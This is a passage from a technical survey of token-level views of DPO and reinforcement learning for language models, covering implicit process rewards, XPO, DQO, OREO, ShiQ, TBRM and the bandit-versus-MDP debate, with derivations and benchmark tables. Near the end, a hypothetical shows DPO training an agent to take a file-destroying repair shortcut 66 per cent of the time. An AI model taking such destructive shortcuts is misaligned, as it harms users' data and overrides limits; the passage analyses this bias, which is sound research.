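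In one ablation, Cui and colleagues compared using the implicit model as a source of rewards with using it as a value function, where the advantage is l − v(s_t). Rewards worked better, and they concluded that process rewards are more useful than value models. But the two formulas differ only by r̂(y), which is the same for every token of an answer. Plain REINFORCE averaged 36.0. Subtracting v(s_t) raised the average to 36.6, and also adding r̂(y) raised it to 37.8, so the larger gain came from a score for the whole answer.

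These differences are too small to settle the matter. The 0.6-point gain from v(s_t) depends on AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition on which the score rose from 6.7 to 16.7 per cent, or three more problems solved. Those three problems add 1.4 points to the seven-benchmark average, so scores on the other six benchmarks fell slightly on average.

Cui and colleagues also describe PRIME as potential-based shaping, which would leave the optimal policy unchanged. The theorem behind this guarantee requires finished texts to have a potential of zero, but in PRIME the added rewards sum to r̂(y) rather than zero. RS-PPO meets the condition by subtracting that sum at the end.

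The implicit scores clearly save time compared with VinePPO, which estimates the value of a prefix by sampling completions from it. In 96 steps with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, VinePPO reached 18.4 per cent on a mathematics test in 13.9 hours, while PRIME reached 18.8 per cent in 1.2 hours.

Wang and colleagues describe a method called PURE, which starts from the premise that process rewards contain errors. Summing these rewards over the rest of a response amplifies the errors, and the policy can learn to produce steps with wrongly high scores. Adding up token rewards carries the same risk.

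*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) adapts the idea to agents that act in an environment, where a step is a complete action instead of a token. It trains the reward model with a DPO-style loss on pairs of attempts at the same task, so unlike PRIME, it isn't limited to right-or-wrong outcomes. It uses the policy's previous version as the reference. However, the token-level derivation of DPO assumes deterministic transitions. When an agent can't predict what a website or another program will return, the summed log-ratios may also reflect luck.

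### Changing the loss instead

Other methods stay closer to DPO and change how the loss treats individual tokens. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces TDPO, which adds a forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), at each position. This divergence covers the whole vocabulary, while the DPO loss uses only the probabilities of tokens that occur in the two responses. By the identity that explained falling likelihoods, the divergence multiplied by −β is the average implicit reward of the next token under the reference model. TDPO therefore directly controls a quantity that DPO changes only as a side effect. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, TDPO scored 20.1 on AlpacaEval 2 after length correction, compared with 17.4 for DPO. It scored slightly lower than DPO without the correction, and no better on Arena-Hard.

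*TGDPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses token rewards from outside the loss. It splits PPO's optimisation problem for a whole response into a series of problems for single tokens, adds the outside reward to each and derives the optimal policy for a token in closed form. Unlike DPO, TGDPO can weight the tokens of one response differently, so it can give a wrong digit more weight if the outside rewards identify it. Its benefit depends on those rewards, which contain no new human judgements if they come from another DPO model trained on the same pairs.

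In *Inverse-Q*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2024) train without preference pairs, so their method, unlike DPO, can learn from responses that nobody has compared. It estimates an optimal policy from the model's own responses and uses that policy to guide training at each token, without a separate reward or value model. They report that it matches, and may surpass, PPO in speed of convergence and agreement with human preferences.

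*TokenRatio* (ICML 2026) changes the preference model itself. It assumes that a Bradley-Terry model applies to the choice between next tokens after a given prefix, and derives a loss that needs only ordinary comparisons of whole responses. It criticises earlier token-level losses for spreading a whole-response objective over the tokens and leaving the best policy at each prefix implicit. With unlimited data, this makes no difference, because comparisons of whole responses already determine the optimal probability of every token, as the two-token example showed. An explicit condition at each prefix can therefore help only when data are limited. It also adds an assumption about choices between single tokens that comparisons of whole responses don't test directly.

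## Training logits as Q-values on scored responses (2024 to 2026)

In DPO, the soft Bellman equation holds whatever the logits are. When the reward instead comes from scores for single responses, such as right-or-wrong labels, the two sides of the equation can differ, and an algorithm can train the logits to make them equal. Several algorithms published since 2024 do this without preference pairs. An earlier algorithm kept the pairs and interpreted the logits as Q-values to decide which responses to explore.

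### Exploratory Preference Optimization

Online DPO collects preferences during training. In each round, the current policy generates two responses to a prompt, a judge picks the better one, and the next round trains on the enlarged dataset. If the reference policy hardly ever generates the best response, the algorithm may never sample it. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proved this for a choice between two actions. For any β below about 0.087, there is a reference policy for which online DPO stays at least 1/8 below the best regularised reward for ½ exp(1/(8β)) rounds, with constant probability. With β at 0.01, that is about 134,000 rounds.

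Their algorithm, XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss:

L = L_DPO + α Σ_i log π(ỹ_i | x_i)

Here L_DPO sums over all pairs collected so far. In each round, XPO compares a response from the current policy with a response ỹ from the reference policy. The new term lowers the probability of the reference policy's responses, which leaves more probability for unusual ones. The strength of this term is set by α. On average, the term rewards a larger KL( π_ref ‖ π ), by the identity that explained falling likelihoods.

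The justification comes from the Bellman equation. Take any Q-function, leave the reference term out of it, and let V be its soft value and π its policy. Then every response satisfies

β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) = r(x, y) − V(x) + Σ_t [ Q(s_t, a_t) − r(s_t, a_t) − V(s_{t+1}) ]

The bracket is the Bellman error of one token, measured against the true reward. DPO does not have access to that reward, but its loss pushes differences between log-ratios towards differences between true returns, which brings the summed errors closer together across responses to the same prompt. Xie and colleagues call this implicit Q*-approximation. When the errors are small, V(x) is close to r(x, y) − β log(π/π_ref), so a lower log-probability for a given response means a higher estimate of the prompt's value. XPO therefore favours a policy with a high value estimate among those that fit the data about equally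 well. Sampling from that policy either earns a high reward or produces responses that show where the estimate is wrong.

After T rounds, the best policy found falls short of the optimum by at most roughly

(V_max + R_max) exp(2R_max) √( C log|Π| / T )

leaving out constants and logarithms of T. Here |Π| is the number of candidate policies, R_max is the largest possible return and V_max bounds the size of the implicit reward. C, the coverability, measures how well one ideally chosen distribution could cover the responses of every candidate policy. It is at most 2 in the two-action example. Earlier guarantees depended instead on how well the reference policy covers those responses, and that factor can reach exp(V_max/β). The theorem assumes that the candidates include the optimal policy and that every round finds the exact minimum of a loss that isn't convex.

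XPO doesn't really need to treat tokens as actions. The failure of online DPO is a bandit result, V(x) is just β log Z(x), and two other groups added similar bonuses to DPO at about the same time using only the bandit formulation. The multi-step analysis extends the guarantee to other problems with deterministic transitions. Xie and colleagues note that, for text, covering all states and actions is equivalent to covering all responses.

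They tested XPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with three rounds of training. It scored 29.4 on AlpacaEval 2 after length correction and 27.2 on Arena-Hard, while the same procedure without the bonus scored 27.3 and 24.9. They caution that win rates can differ by 3 to 4 points between random seeds, so these gains could be noise.

### DQO and OREO

DPO needs both a right and a wrong solution to the same problem, and a model's attempts at a hard problem may all be wrong. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization*, train on single scored responses instead. Their algorithm, DQO, writes the Q-function in terms of the language model and a second network, V:

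Q(s, a) = β log π(a | s) + V(s)

Substituting this into the soft Bellman equation gives an error for each token:

e_t = V(s_t) + β log( π(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t) ) − r_t − V(s_{t+1})

DQO trains both networks to reduce e_t², as path consistency learning does. Treating the whole response as one action gives the loss used by Direct Reward Optimization (DRO), an earlier bandit method that also has a value network.

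The plain version learned badly, so Ji and colleagues made two changes. First, they replaced the target V(s_{t+1}), which is unreliable early in training, with a weighted average of targets that extend further ahead. A parameter λ sets the weights. The best value was λ = 1, at which the target uses only the rewards and log-ratios up to the end of the response and, as in DPO, no estimates of later values. Lowering λ to 0.95 cut accuracy on GSM8K from 64.5 to 60.2 per cent.

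The second change gives more weight, up to a cap, to stored responses that the current policy is likely to generate. In theory the weights are unnecessary, because the correct solution makes every error zero on any data, but they can matter when the networks can't reach zero error. Without the weights in the policy's loss, accuracy on GSM8K fell below 59 per cent.

With both changes, Gemma-1.1-it-7B solved 64.5 per cent of GSM8K, compared with 63.5 after DPO and 62.9 after DRO. On MATH, its lead over DRO was 0.3 points. The lead was much larger for a Qwen2.5-Math-7B model that had learned to write long solutions, which scored 74.2 per cent on MATH, compared with 66.9 after DRO. DRO treats the whole response as one action, so these results support treating tokens as actions, most clearly for long solutions. On Gemma, though, the weights made a bigger difference than the 1.6 points between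 DQO and DRO on GSM8K.

DQO can also use rewards for intermediate steps, which a method that treats the whole response as one action has to add up into a single reward. Ji and colleagues made such rewards by completing each prefix of a failed solution 20 times and crediting the prefix if any completion was right. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points on GSM8K and 0.3 on MATH, about as much as results vary between sampling seeds.

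*Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning* addresses the same problem with OREO, the algorithm whose value function guided the beam search described earlier. OREO's equation runs from each token to the end of the response:

V(s_t) = R_t − β Σ_{i≥t} log( π(a_i | s_i) / π_ref(a_i | s_i) )

R_t is the reward still to come. DPO uses this equation only at the prompt, while OREO enforces it at every prefix. OREO trains both the value network and the policy to reduce the squared difference between the two sides, but it modifies the policy's gradient. The last token's log-ratio appears in every prefix's equation and the first token's in only one, so an ordinary gradient would train late tokens hardest. OREO therefore uses each equation to update only the log-ratio of the first token after the prefix, holding the later ones fixed. It also adds a KL penalty for stability.

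OREO beat DPO and rejection sampling, which fine-tunes a model on its own correct solutions. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with OREO reached 52.5 per cent on MATH using only the benchmark's training problems. OREO kept improving with further rounds of sampling and training, whereas rejection sampling showed signs of levelling off.

Both algorithms need a value network for their token-level equations. *Direct Value Optimization* (2025) estimates the value of each reasoning step from the outcomes of generated solutions and fits the policy to these estimates with a squared error. The updated model then generates new solutions, which are used to compute new estimates for the next round.

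### ShiQ

The log-sum-exp of a language model's logits already gives a value, so estimating it shouldn't require a second network. DPO leaves this value undetermined. In *ShiQ*, Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025) wanted a loss that determines it, so they started from ordinary soft Q-learning on the logits and fixed three problems in turn.

The first is that sampling requires both models if the logits represent a Q-function without the reference term, because the optimal policy is then proportional to π_ref exp(Q/β). Including the reference term in the Q-function and dividing by β solves this, because the policy is then the softmax of the trained logits.

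The second problem is a bad starting point. If all rewards are zero, the reference policy is already optimal and training should change nothing. But the reference model's raw logits generally violate the Bellman equation, since nothing in its training made their log-sum-exp, v_ref, agree from one prefix to the next. Training would spend its effort on these constants and could damage the policy on the way. Clavier and colleagues remove the mismatch with potential-based shaping, using −β v_ref as the potential. The equation becomes

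β [ ℓ(s_t, a_t) − ℓ_ref(s_t, a_t) ] = r_t + β [ v(s_{t+1}) − v_ref(s_{t+1}) ]

where ℓ and ℓ_ref are the logits of the trained and reference models, v is the log-sum-exp of ℓ, and the last bracket is zero after the end token. With zero rewards, the reference logits now solve it exactly.

The third problem is slow learning from a reward that comes at the end. In a table of separate logits, the first update would affect only the last token, the second would also reach the one before it, and a 500-token response would need 500 updates before its first token learned anything. ShiQ therefore adds up the equation from each position to the end, as OREO does. For a single final reward R, the loss for one response is

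L = Σ_t ( R − β log( π(y_{≥t} | s_t) / π_ref(y_{≥t} | s_t) ) − β [ v(s_t) − v_ref(s_t) ] )²

where y_{≥t} is the rest of the response from token t. At the minimum, β[v(s_t) − v_ref(s_t)] is the soft value of the prefix. Unlike a DPO model, a perfectly trained ShiQ model would thus show in its logits how promising an unfinished response is.

With one reward per response, this brought no visible advantage. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model trained with ShiQ earned about the same reward as one trained with CoPG, a bandit method that uses pairs of scored responses. Both did better than DPO and DRO. ShiQ needs only single responses, which are easier to collect than pairs.

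ShiQ did beat CoPG and a multi-turn version of DPO on BFCL-V3, a test in which a model calls software functions over several turns and can earn a reward in each. In a small grid world with 4 points at an intermediate square and 3 at the goal, only ShiQ learned to collect both. The other methods in that test used only the reward at the end, so part of ShiQ's advantage came from having more information. Clavier and colleagues trained only on stored responses, and they warn that the KL penalty is ShiQ's only protection against errors in a learned reward.

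### Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization

Classical Bellman residual minimisation squares the error at each step and adds up the squares, so it needs a reward for each step. *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces TBRM, an algorithm that adds up the errors over a whole response and then squares the total, so it needs only the final score. Yuan, Chen and colleagues are not the group that derived process rewards from whole-answer labels.

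The derivation uses the logits as Q-values in units of β, with the reference term included. V_θ(s) is the log-sum-exp of the logits in state s, and is zero for a finished text. The Bellman error of one token is

δ_t = logit(s_t, a_t) − r_t/β − log π_ref(a_t | s_t) − V_θ(s_{t+1})

A logit is the token's log-probability plus the log-sum-exp, so logit(s_t, a_t) can give way to log π(a_t | s_t) + V_θ(s_t):

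δ_t = V_θ(s_t) − V_θ(s_{t+1}) − r_t/β + log( π(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t) )

Adding up these errors from the prompt, s_1, to the end cancels every intermediate value. The loss is the average over responses of the squared total:

L_TBRM = E[ ( V_θ(s_1) − r(y)/β + Σ_t log( π(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t) ) )² ]

In the two-token example, β was 1 and the rewards were ln 4 for aa, ln 2 for ab and 0 for the other two responses. If training starts from the reference policy with all logits at zero, V_θ(s_1) is ln 2, every log-ratio is zero, and the totals are −0.69 for aa, 0 for ab and +0.69 for ba and bb. Reducing the squared totals raises the probability of aa and lowers the probabilities of ba and bb. At the optimum, the summed log-ratios are ln 2 for aa, 0 for ab and −ln 2 for ba and bb, and all four totals are zero.

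Starting all logits at zero happens to make V_θ(s_1) correct. If they all started at 3, the policy would be the same but every total would be 3 higher. Training would have to remove the extra 3, because TBRM has no counterpart to ShiQ's second fix.

Adding the same constant to all of the first token's logits changes V_θ(s_1) but not the policy, so the network can learn V_θ(s_1) freely for each prompt. The later log-sum-exps don't appear in the loss, so TBRM doesn't learn the values of unfinished responses, and its gradient multiplies the log-probability of every token in a response by the same total. Yuan and colleagues write that credit assignment happens through learning itself. As with DPO, it has to come from comparing many responses.

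The bandit derivation leads to the same loss. The 2023 formula for the reward, divided by β, is r/β = log(π*/π_ref) + log Z(x). Replacing log Z(x) with V_θ(s_1) and squaring the difference between the two sides gives L_TBRM. Yuan and colleagues find that the methods closest to theirs are single-response methods that mostly come from the bandit formulation. Those methods estimate log Z(x) separately, with several samples per prompt or, in DRO, a second network. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes another solution, A*-PO, which estimates the optimal value before training and then needs one new response per prompt. TBRM takes this value from the first token's logits, so it needs no separate estimate.

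### From two responses to DPO's margin

For two responses y and y′ to the same prompt, V_θ(s_1) is the same, so it disappears when one total is subtracted from the other. Squaring the difference and multiplying by β² gives

( m − [ r(y) − r(y′) ] )², with m = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) − β log( π(y′ | x) / π_ref(y′ | x) )

Here m is the margin inside the DPO loss. DPO puts m through a logistic function because its training data record only which response won. With scores for both responses, an algorithm can fit m directly to the difference between the scores. If one response scores 1 and the other 0, the best margin is 1 and widening it further increases the loss, whereas DPO's loss for a single pair always falls as the margin grows.

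The single-response loss contains this pairwise loss. With several responses to a prompt, the average of the squared totals equals their variance plus the square of their mean. The variance depends only on differences between responses, so V_θ(s_1) affects only the mean.

### The cost of learning from totals

A small loss on the training data doesn't guarantee a good policy, because the trained policy generates different responses. A bound is usually transferred from the training distribution to the policy's distribution by multiplying it by a ratio of probabilities. For whole responses, this ratio is a product over tokens, so if the new policy makes each of 500 tokens 1.1 times as likely, the response becomes about 5 × 10²⁰ times as likely. Theorists therefore expected learning from only a total score to require exponentially more data than learning from a reward for each step.

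Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, showed that this needn't happen. Let f assign an error between −1 and 1 to each state and action, and let f(τ) be the sum along a path τ of H steps. Their change-of-trajectory-measure lemma states that, up to a constant factor,

E_π[ |f(τ)| ] ≤ √( H³ C_sa E_μ[ f(τ)² ] )

where μ is the policy that produced the data. C_sa is the largest ratio between the frequencies with which π and μ reach any one state and take a given action there. The bound grows with a power of the length and contains no product over steps.

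Errors along a path can cancel, so a total of zero could hide an error of +5 early on and −5 later. The proof addresses this with the Markov property, by which what happens after a state doesn't depend on how the agent reached it. Suppose some paths reach a state with an accumulated error of +5 and others with −5, and that the errors after that state are also either +5 or −5. Some paths will then combine +5 with +5, for a total of 10. So if the totals are nearly always small, the errors before a frequently visited state must be nearly the same on every route to it, and so must the errors after it. The new policy visits states where this fails at most C_sa times as often as the old policy did, so they remain rare.

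Jia and colleagues conclude that scores for outcomes are statistically about as good as scores for steps, up to powers of the length. For DPO with deterministic transitions, they bound the shortfall from the optimal regularised reward by a constant times

H^(3/2) V_max exp(2V_max) √( C_sa log|Π| / N )

where N is the number of preference pairs and C_sa is now the largest such ratio over all candidate policies. Earlier bounds had the ratio for whole paths in its place. Yuan and colleagues later simplified the proof and improved the lemma by a factor of H², in a version that bounds the average total error:

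( E_π[f(τ)] )² ≤ ( 1 + Σ_h χ²_h ) E_μ[ f(τ)² ]

The χ² divergence χ²_h measures how differently the two policies distribute states and actions at step h. TBRM provably approaches the optimal policy with data from any source, at a rate that depends on these divergences.

Most of this gain disappears for language models. The argument relies on different routes leading to the same state, but in text generation the state is the whole text so far, which only one sequence of tokens can produce. The probability of reaching the last state and taking the last action is therefore the probability of the entire response, so C_sa is as large as the ratio for whole responses. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this and point to robotics as a field where their bound for DPO can be much tighter.

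Suppose the old policy chooses between two tokens with equal probability at each of 500 steps, and the new one chooses with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Each choice contributes a χ² divergence of 0.04. The factor in the improved lemma is 1 + 500 × 0.04 = 21 if the state doesn't record earlier choices, but when the state is the whole text, the divergence at the last step alone is 1.04⁵⁰⁰ − 1, or about 330 million. A standard inequality applied directly to whole responses gives a bound at least as good, so the lemma adds nothing for text. The convergence theorem for TBRM still holds, but for a language model its guarantee can still worsen exponentially with response length when the data come from a very different policy.

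### Results in mathematics

TBRM's experiments avoid that difficulty because the current policy generated the training responses. This also makes TBRM similar to existing methods. With such responses, the part of the average update that acts through the log-probabilities equals an ordinary policy gradient for the KL-regularised reward, with V_θ(s_1) as a baseline. The remaining part trains the baseline. The experiments therefore test a simple online algorithm more than the use of old data.

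Yuan and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-Math models on about 17,400 mathematics problems, with β at 0.002 and responses of up to 2,048 tokens. They compared TBRM with PPO, using one response per prompt, and with GRPO, using four. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the competition AIME 2024 and the average over all six benchmarks:

| Method | Responses per prompt | 1.5B: AIME 2024 | 1.5B: average | 7B: AIME 2024 | 7B: average |
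|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 5.0 | 23.8 | 10.6 | 25.8 |
| PPO | 1 | 11.4 | 32.9 | 25.4 | 41.9 |
| TBRM | 1 | 13.2 | 33.8 | 24.1 | 42.9 |
| GRPO | 4 | 13.0 | 34.6 | 28.9 | 44.1 |
| TBRM | 4 | 14.3 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 45.4 |

With equal numbers of responses, TBRM's average is 0.8 to 1.3 points higher. But PPO did better on AIME 2024 with the larger model, and GRPO did better on two of the six benchmarks with the smaller one. The difference between 30.5 and 28.9 per cent on AIME 2024 is about half a problem out of 30, although averaging over 32 answers to each problem reduces the sampling noise. All the methods improved on the untrained models by far more than they differed from one another.

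With one response per prompt on the 7-billion-parameter model, TBRM used a third less GPU memory than PPO and ran 1.3 times as fast, because it has no critic to train. With four responses per prompt, it used similar resources to GRPO. TBRM with one response ran 3.1 times as fast as GRPO with four, and its average score came within 1.3 points of GRPO's.

Because β is small, training presumably stops far from the loss's minimum. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, their rewards divided by β differ by 500, so their summed log-ratios must also differ by 500 at the optimum. To get there, training would have to raise the probability of a right answer relative to a wrong one by a factor of e⁵⁰⁰.

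A follow-up study applied TBRM to Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The study subtracted from each response's total the average total of the other responses to the same prompt, and mixed the resulting loss with the original one. The subtraction removes V_θ(s_1), so the added loss is another form of the pairwise regression. After 150 steps, the model trained with the mixed loss solved 84 per cent of puzzles at least once in 16 attempts, against 74 per cent with plain TBRM, but it solved 46 per cent in a single attempt, against 55 per cent. The test covered one puzzle, a small Qwen model and at most about 200 training steps, so it is weak evidence about larger models or other tasks.

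## Whether the token-level problem is only a bandit (2024 to 2026)

TBRM's loss and XPO's exploration bonus also follow from the bandit formulation, although both algorithms came out of a token-level analysis. Some researchers conclude more broadly that training a language model is a bandit problem and that describing it as a token-level MDP adds nothing. Their argument is good as long as the model writes the whole response, but it fails when users, tools or web pages write part of the text.

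### A response as one arm

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, argue that a response is a single bandit action, or arm, that the model builds token by token. In most MDPs an action changes something outside the agent, such as the position of a robot. In text generation a state is only a record of the tokens already chosen, each token leads to exactly one next state, and the reward arrives when the response is complete. Cai (2025), in *One Framework to Rule Them All*, adds that a response doesn't affect which prompt comes next, because developers draw prompts independently from a fixed dataset.

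Cai supports this with a calculation of the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model raises the average reward fastest. Without the KL penalty, the token-level and bandit forms agree:

E[ Σ_t Q(s_t, y_t) ∇ log π(y_t | s_t) ] = E[ r(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x) ]

Cai attributes this to deterministic transitions, but the identity holds without them. The log-probability of a robot's path is the sum of the policy's log-probabilities and the environment's, and only the policy's depend on the parameters being trained. The same identity therefore holds when transitions are random, with the return of the path in place of r(x, y), so it can't be used to show that text generation is a special case.

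Cai also rewrites the DPO gradient as a REINFORCE update with a reward of +1 for the preferred response and −1 for the rejected one. On this reading, the log-ratio only sets a weight that stops training from pushing apart pairs the model already separates well, much as clipping does in PPO, and is not itself a reward. The labels do supply the direction of each update, but REINFORCE needs responses from the current policy, while DPO normally uses stored ones. Rewards of +1 and −1 also don't predict where training ends. With unlimited comparisons, differences between log-ratios converge to differences in return, which is why the log-ratio deserves to be called a reward. Cai proposes an algorithm that combines both families of methods but doesn't test it.

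### REINFORCE with whole responses

*Back to Basics* puts the bandit view to an experimental test. Its REINFORCE update for a response is

( R(x, y) − b ) ∇ log π(y | x)

where R is the reward model's score minus the KL penalty and b is a running average of past rewards. RLOO instead takes b from the other responses to the same prompt. For comparison, the researchers trained a "vanilla" policy gradient, which treats tokens as actions. It learns a separate baseline for every prefix and counts only the rewards from each token onwards. PPO adds clipping and relies more on the critic's estimates of later values.

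The models were Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B, trained on TL;DR or on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (HH). GPT-4 compared their answers to 1,000 test prompts with reference answers, which gave these win rates in per cent:

| Method | Action | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four samples | Response | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| REINFORCE | Response | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
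| Vanilla policy gradient | Token | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | Token | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | Either | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

The cleanest comparison of the two views is between REINFORCE and the vanilla policy gradient, whose win rates differ by only 0.3 to 3.0 points. With 1,000 prompts, a single win rate near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 3 points. Treating tokens as actions therefore brought no visible benefit and did little harm. PPO's larger deficit must come mostly from its other components. In the Llama experiment, its answers also averaged only 16.5 tokens, against 47.2 for REINFORCE, which is a disadvantage with GPT-4 as the judge.

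The experiments suggest that the critic is the main problem. PPO's λ setting controls how much it relies on the critic's value estimates rather than the rewards that follow. The reward fell steadily as λ decreased from 1, where the estimates serve only as a baseline. Clipping affected less than 5 per cent of the loss terms on average, and removing it did no harm. The researchers explain that a pretrained model concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens, so there is less noise to reduce than in robotics or games. They tested only rewards for complete responses and left intermediate rewards to later work.

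### GRPO as filtered fine-tuning

Samineni and colleagues apply the bandit argument to GRPO, which gives every token of a response the same advantage. They drop the KL penalty, assume that the probability ratios stay within the clipping range, and set the reward to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Every right answer to a question then has the same positive advantage, and every wrong answer has the same negative advantage. They call the resulting procedure filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning. The model generates answers, a checker sorts them, and the update raises the log-probability of every token in the right answers and lowers that of every token in the wrong ones.

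The methods still weight answers differently. If the model solves a question with probability p, GRPO's advantage is √((1 − p)/p) for a right answer and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a wrong one. At p = 0.1 these are 3 and −0.33, whereas the fine-tuning method always uses 1 and −1. Ignoring adjustments for length and the filtering of questions, the average update for one question is

- ∇p / √(p(1 − p)) for GRPO
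- 2∇p for fine-tuning on right and wrong answers

The two updates point in the same direction and are equal at p = 0.5, but GRPO gives more weight to very hard and very easy questions. Because the fine-tuning method is REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and −1, the reduction shows only that GRPO is close to a simple policy gradient, not that it isn't really reinforcement learning.

Samineni and colleagues trained two Qwen-2.5 models on GSM8K and on Countdown, the puzzle about reaching a target number. Accuracy in per cent was:

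| Method | 0.5B: GSM8K | 0.5B: Countdown | 1.5B: GSM8K | 1.5B: Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.9 | 37.7 | 78.2 | 71.4 |
| Fine-tuning, right and wrong answers | 55.7 | 37.9 | 76.4 | 65.9 |
| Fine-tuning, right answers only | 51.7 | 44.0 | 75.0 | 53.6 |
| Fine-tuning, wrong answers only | 55.3 | 0.0 | 76.0 | 0.0 |

GRPO and fine-tuning on both kinds of answer give similar results on GSM8K, including for larger models. Qwen3-8B reached 92.1 per cent with GRPO and 91.5 with the fine-tuning. The results differ more on other tests. On Countdown, the 5.5-point gap for the 1.5-billion-parameter model exceeds the sampling error of about 4 points for 1,000 test problems. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model, trained on GSM8K and tested on the harder MATH-500, scored 40.8 per cent before training, 34.0 after GRPO and 49.4 after the fine-tuning. The paper calls the fine-tuning result "slightly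 higher", but a 15-point gap is hard to reconcile with equivalence.

The same paper explains why responses often grow longer during GRPO training. GRPO divides a response's advantage by its length, so a longer wrong answer gets a smaller penalty per token. In the Countdown runs, wrong answers became much longer under GRPO and under fine-tuning on both right and wrong answers, but not under fine-tuning on right answers alone. This is good evidence that increases in length don't always reflect better reasoning. It has little bearing on MDPs, though, because developers can remove the division by length without changing what counts as a state or an action.

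### Equal optima, different methods

The two formulations have the same optimal policy, as the two-token example showed, but some methods for finding it may still be better than others. A Rubik's cube also has deterministic moves and a single reward at the end, so each sequence of moves could be called an arm, yet a solver that evaluates positions along the way does far better than one that tries complete sequences. The bandit argument is stronger for text than for the cube because cube positions recur, which lets a solver reuse what it has learned about them. With text, any reuse depends on the network's ability to generalise.

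Estimates of the same gradient can also differ greatly in noise. Suppose a response has 100 tokens, each independently right or wrong with equal probability, and the final score is the number of right ones. A right token has an advantage of 0.5 and a wrong one −0.5. With these exact advantages, the gradient for the logit of the right token at any position is 0.25 in every sample. If the response's score minus the average score replaces the advantage, the gradient still averages 0.25, but its standard deviation is about 2.5 because the other 99 tokens also affect the score. It then takes about 10,000 responses to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the gradient.

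A training program can only estimate the advantages, and a poor critic can do more harm than good, which is one way to read PPO's results in *Back to Basics*. Token-level training can do better with a better source of token rewards, as it did when Zhong and colleagues spread the DPO reward over the tokens instead of giving it all at the end.

The reduction of GRPO to fine-tuning also depends on giving every token in a response the same advantage, which the soft Q-function doesn't do. In the two-token example, the optimal log-ratios for the response ab are +0.41 for a and −0.41 for b, while GRPO and DPO's own gradient would each push both tokens in the same direction. The objection is therefore fair as a description of how DPO trains. The token-level view matters when a method uses the tokens' log-ratios separately after training, for instance to rank unfinished responses or to reward single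 tokens. The bandit solution yields the same log-ratios, but only if the response is split into tokens.

### When the model doesn't write all the text

In a conversation or a task with tools, the model acts in turns. After an action a_t, which may be a token or a complete message, the environment may add text o_t, such as a user's reply, a program's output or a web page. The next state s_{t+1} consists of s_t, a_t and o_t. Because the model doesn't choose o_t, it can no longer choose the finished transcript as a bandit arm.

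The soft Bellman equation now contains an average over the possible next states:

Q*(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + β log π_ref(a_t | s_t) + E[ V*(s_{t+1}) | s_t, a_t ]

Solving for the reward and adding up over the steps works as before, except that each step subtracts the expected value of the next state, while the following step adds the value of the state that actually occurred. What is left over is a new sum:

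return = V*(s_0) + Σ_t β log( π*(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t) ) + Σ_t [ V*(s_{t+1}) − E[ V*(s_{t+1}) | s_t, a_t ] ]

*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) derives this equation for agents that use tools. Each bracket in the last sum measures luck, meaning how much better or worse the environment's text was than expected after the action. Two trajectories from the same prompt share V*(s_0), which cancels, but their luck generally differs. With probability at least 90 per cent, the luck in one trajectory is no larger than four times the square root of its summed variances. Plain DPO omits this sum and so attributes the luck to the policy.

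More data don't correct the error. Suppose an agent can repair a program by a safe method with a reward of 1, or by a shortcut that gives a reward of 2 nine times in ten and otherwise destroys files, for a reward of −20. The shortcut's average reward is −0.2. With β at 1 and a reference policy that chooses either method half the time, the optimal policy takes the shortcut with a probability of 23 per cent. But the Bradley-Terry model predicts that the shortcut beats the safe method in 73 per cent of comparisons when it works and almost never when it fails, or 66 per cent overall. DPO on the agent's own actions reproduces that figure, so the trained policy takes the shortcut 66 per cent of the time, because each disaster counts as only one lost comparison, however large the loss.

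Treating the environment's text as part of the response makes matters slightly worse. If the reference model predicts the environment correctly, DPO on all the text gives the bandit solution, which multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(r/β). The probability of the shortcut is then 71 per cent, because the bandit formula treats whether the shortcut works as something the agent can influence.

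Policy gradients don't have this bias. Luck averages to zero given the state and the action, so with fresh samples it only makes the updates noisier. DPO puts the luck through a logistic function before averaging, so gains and losses no longer cancel. The error also depends on what the judges compare. If they judged decisions by regret, as Contrastive Preference Learning assumes, they would prefer the shortcut only 23 per cent of the time, even when it happened to work, and the DPO loss would give the right policy. For ordinary single responses, judging by regret predicts the same preferences as judging by outcome, which is what automatic checkers of final results do, but here the two lead to opposite behaviour.

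Deterministic transitions don't always remove the problem. Whether the shortcut works may depend entirely on files the agent hasn't opened. Repeating the same commands would then give the same result, but if the text doesn't indicate which case applies, a model trained on many such programs gets the same mixture of wins and losses as it would if the outcome were random.

### Multi-turn versions of DPO

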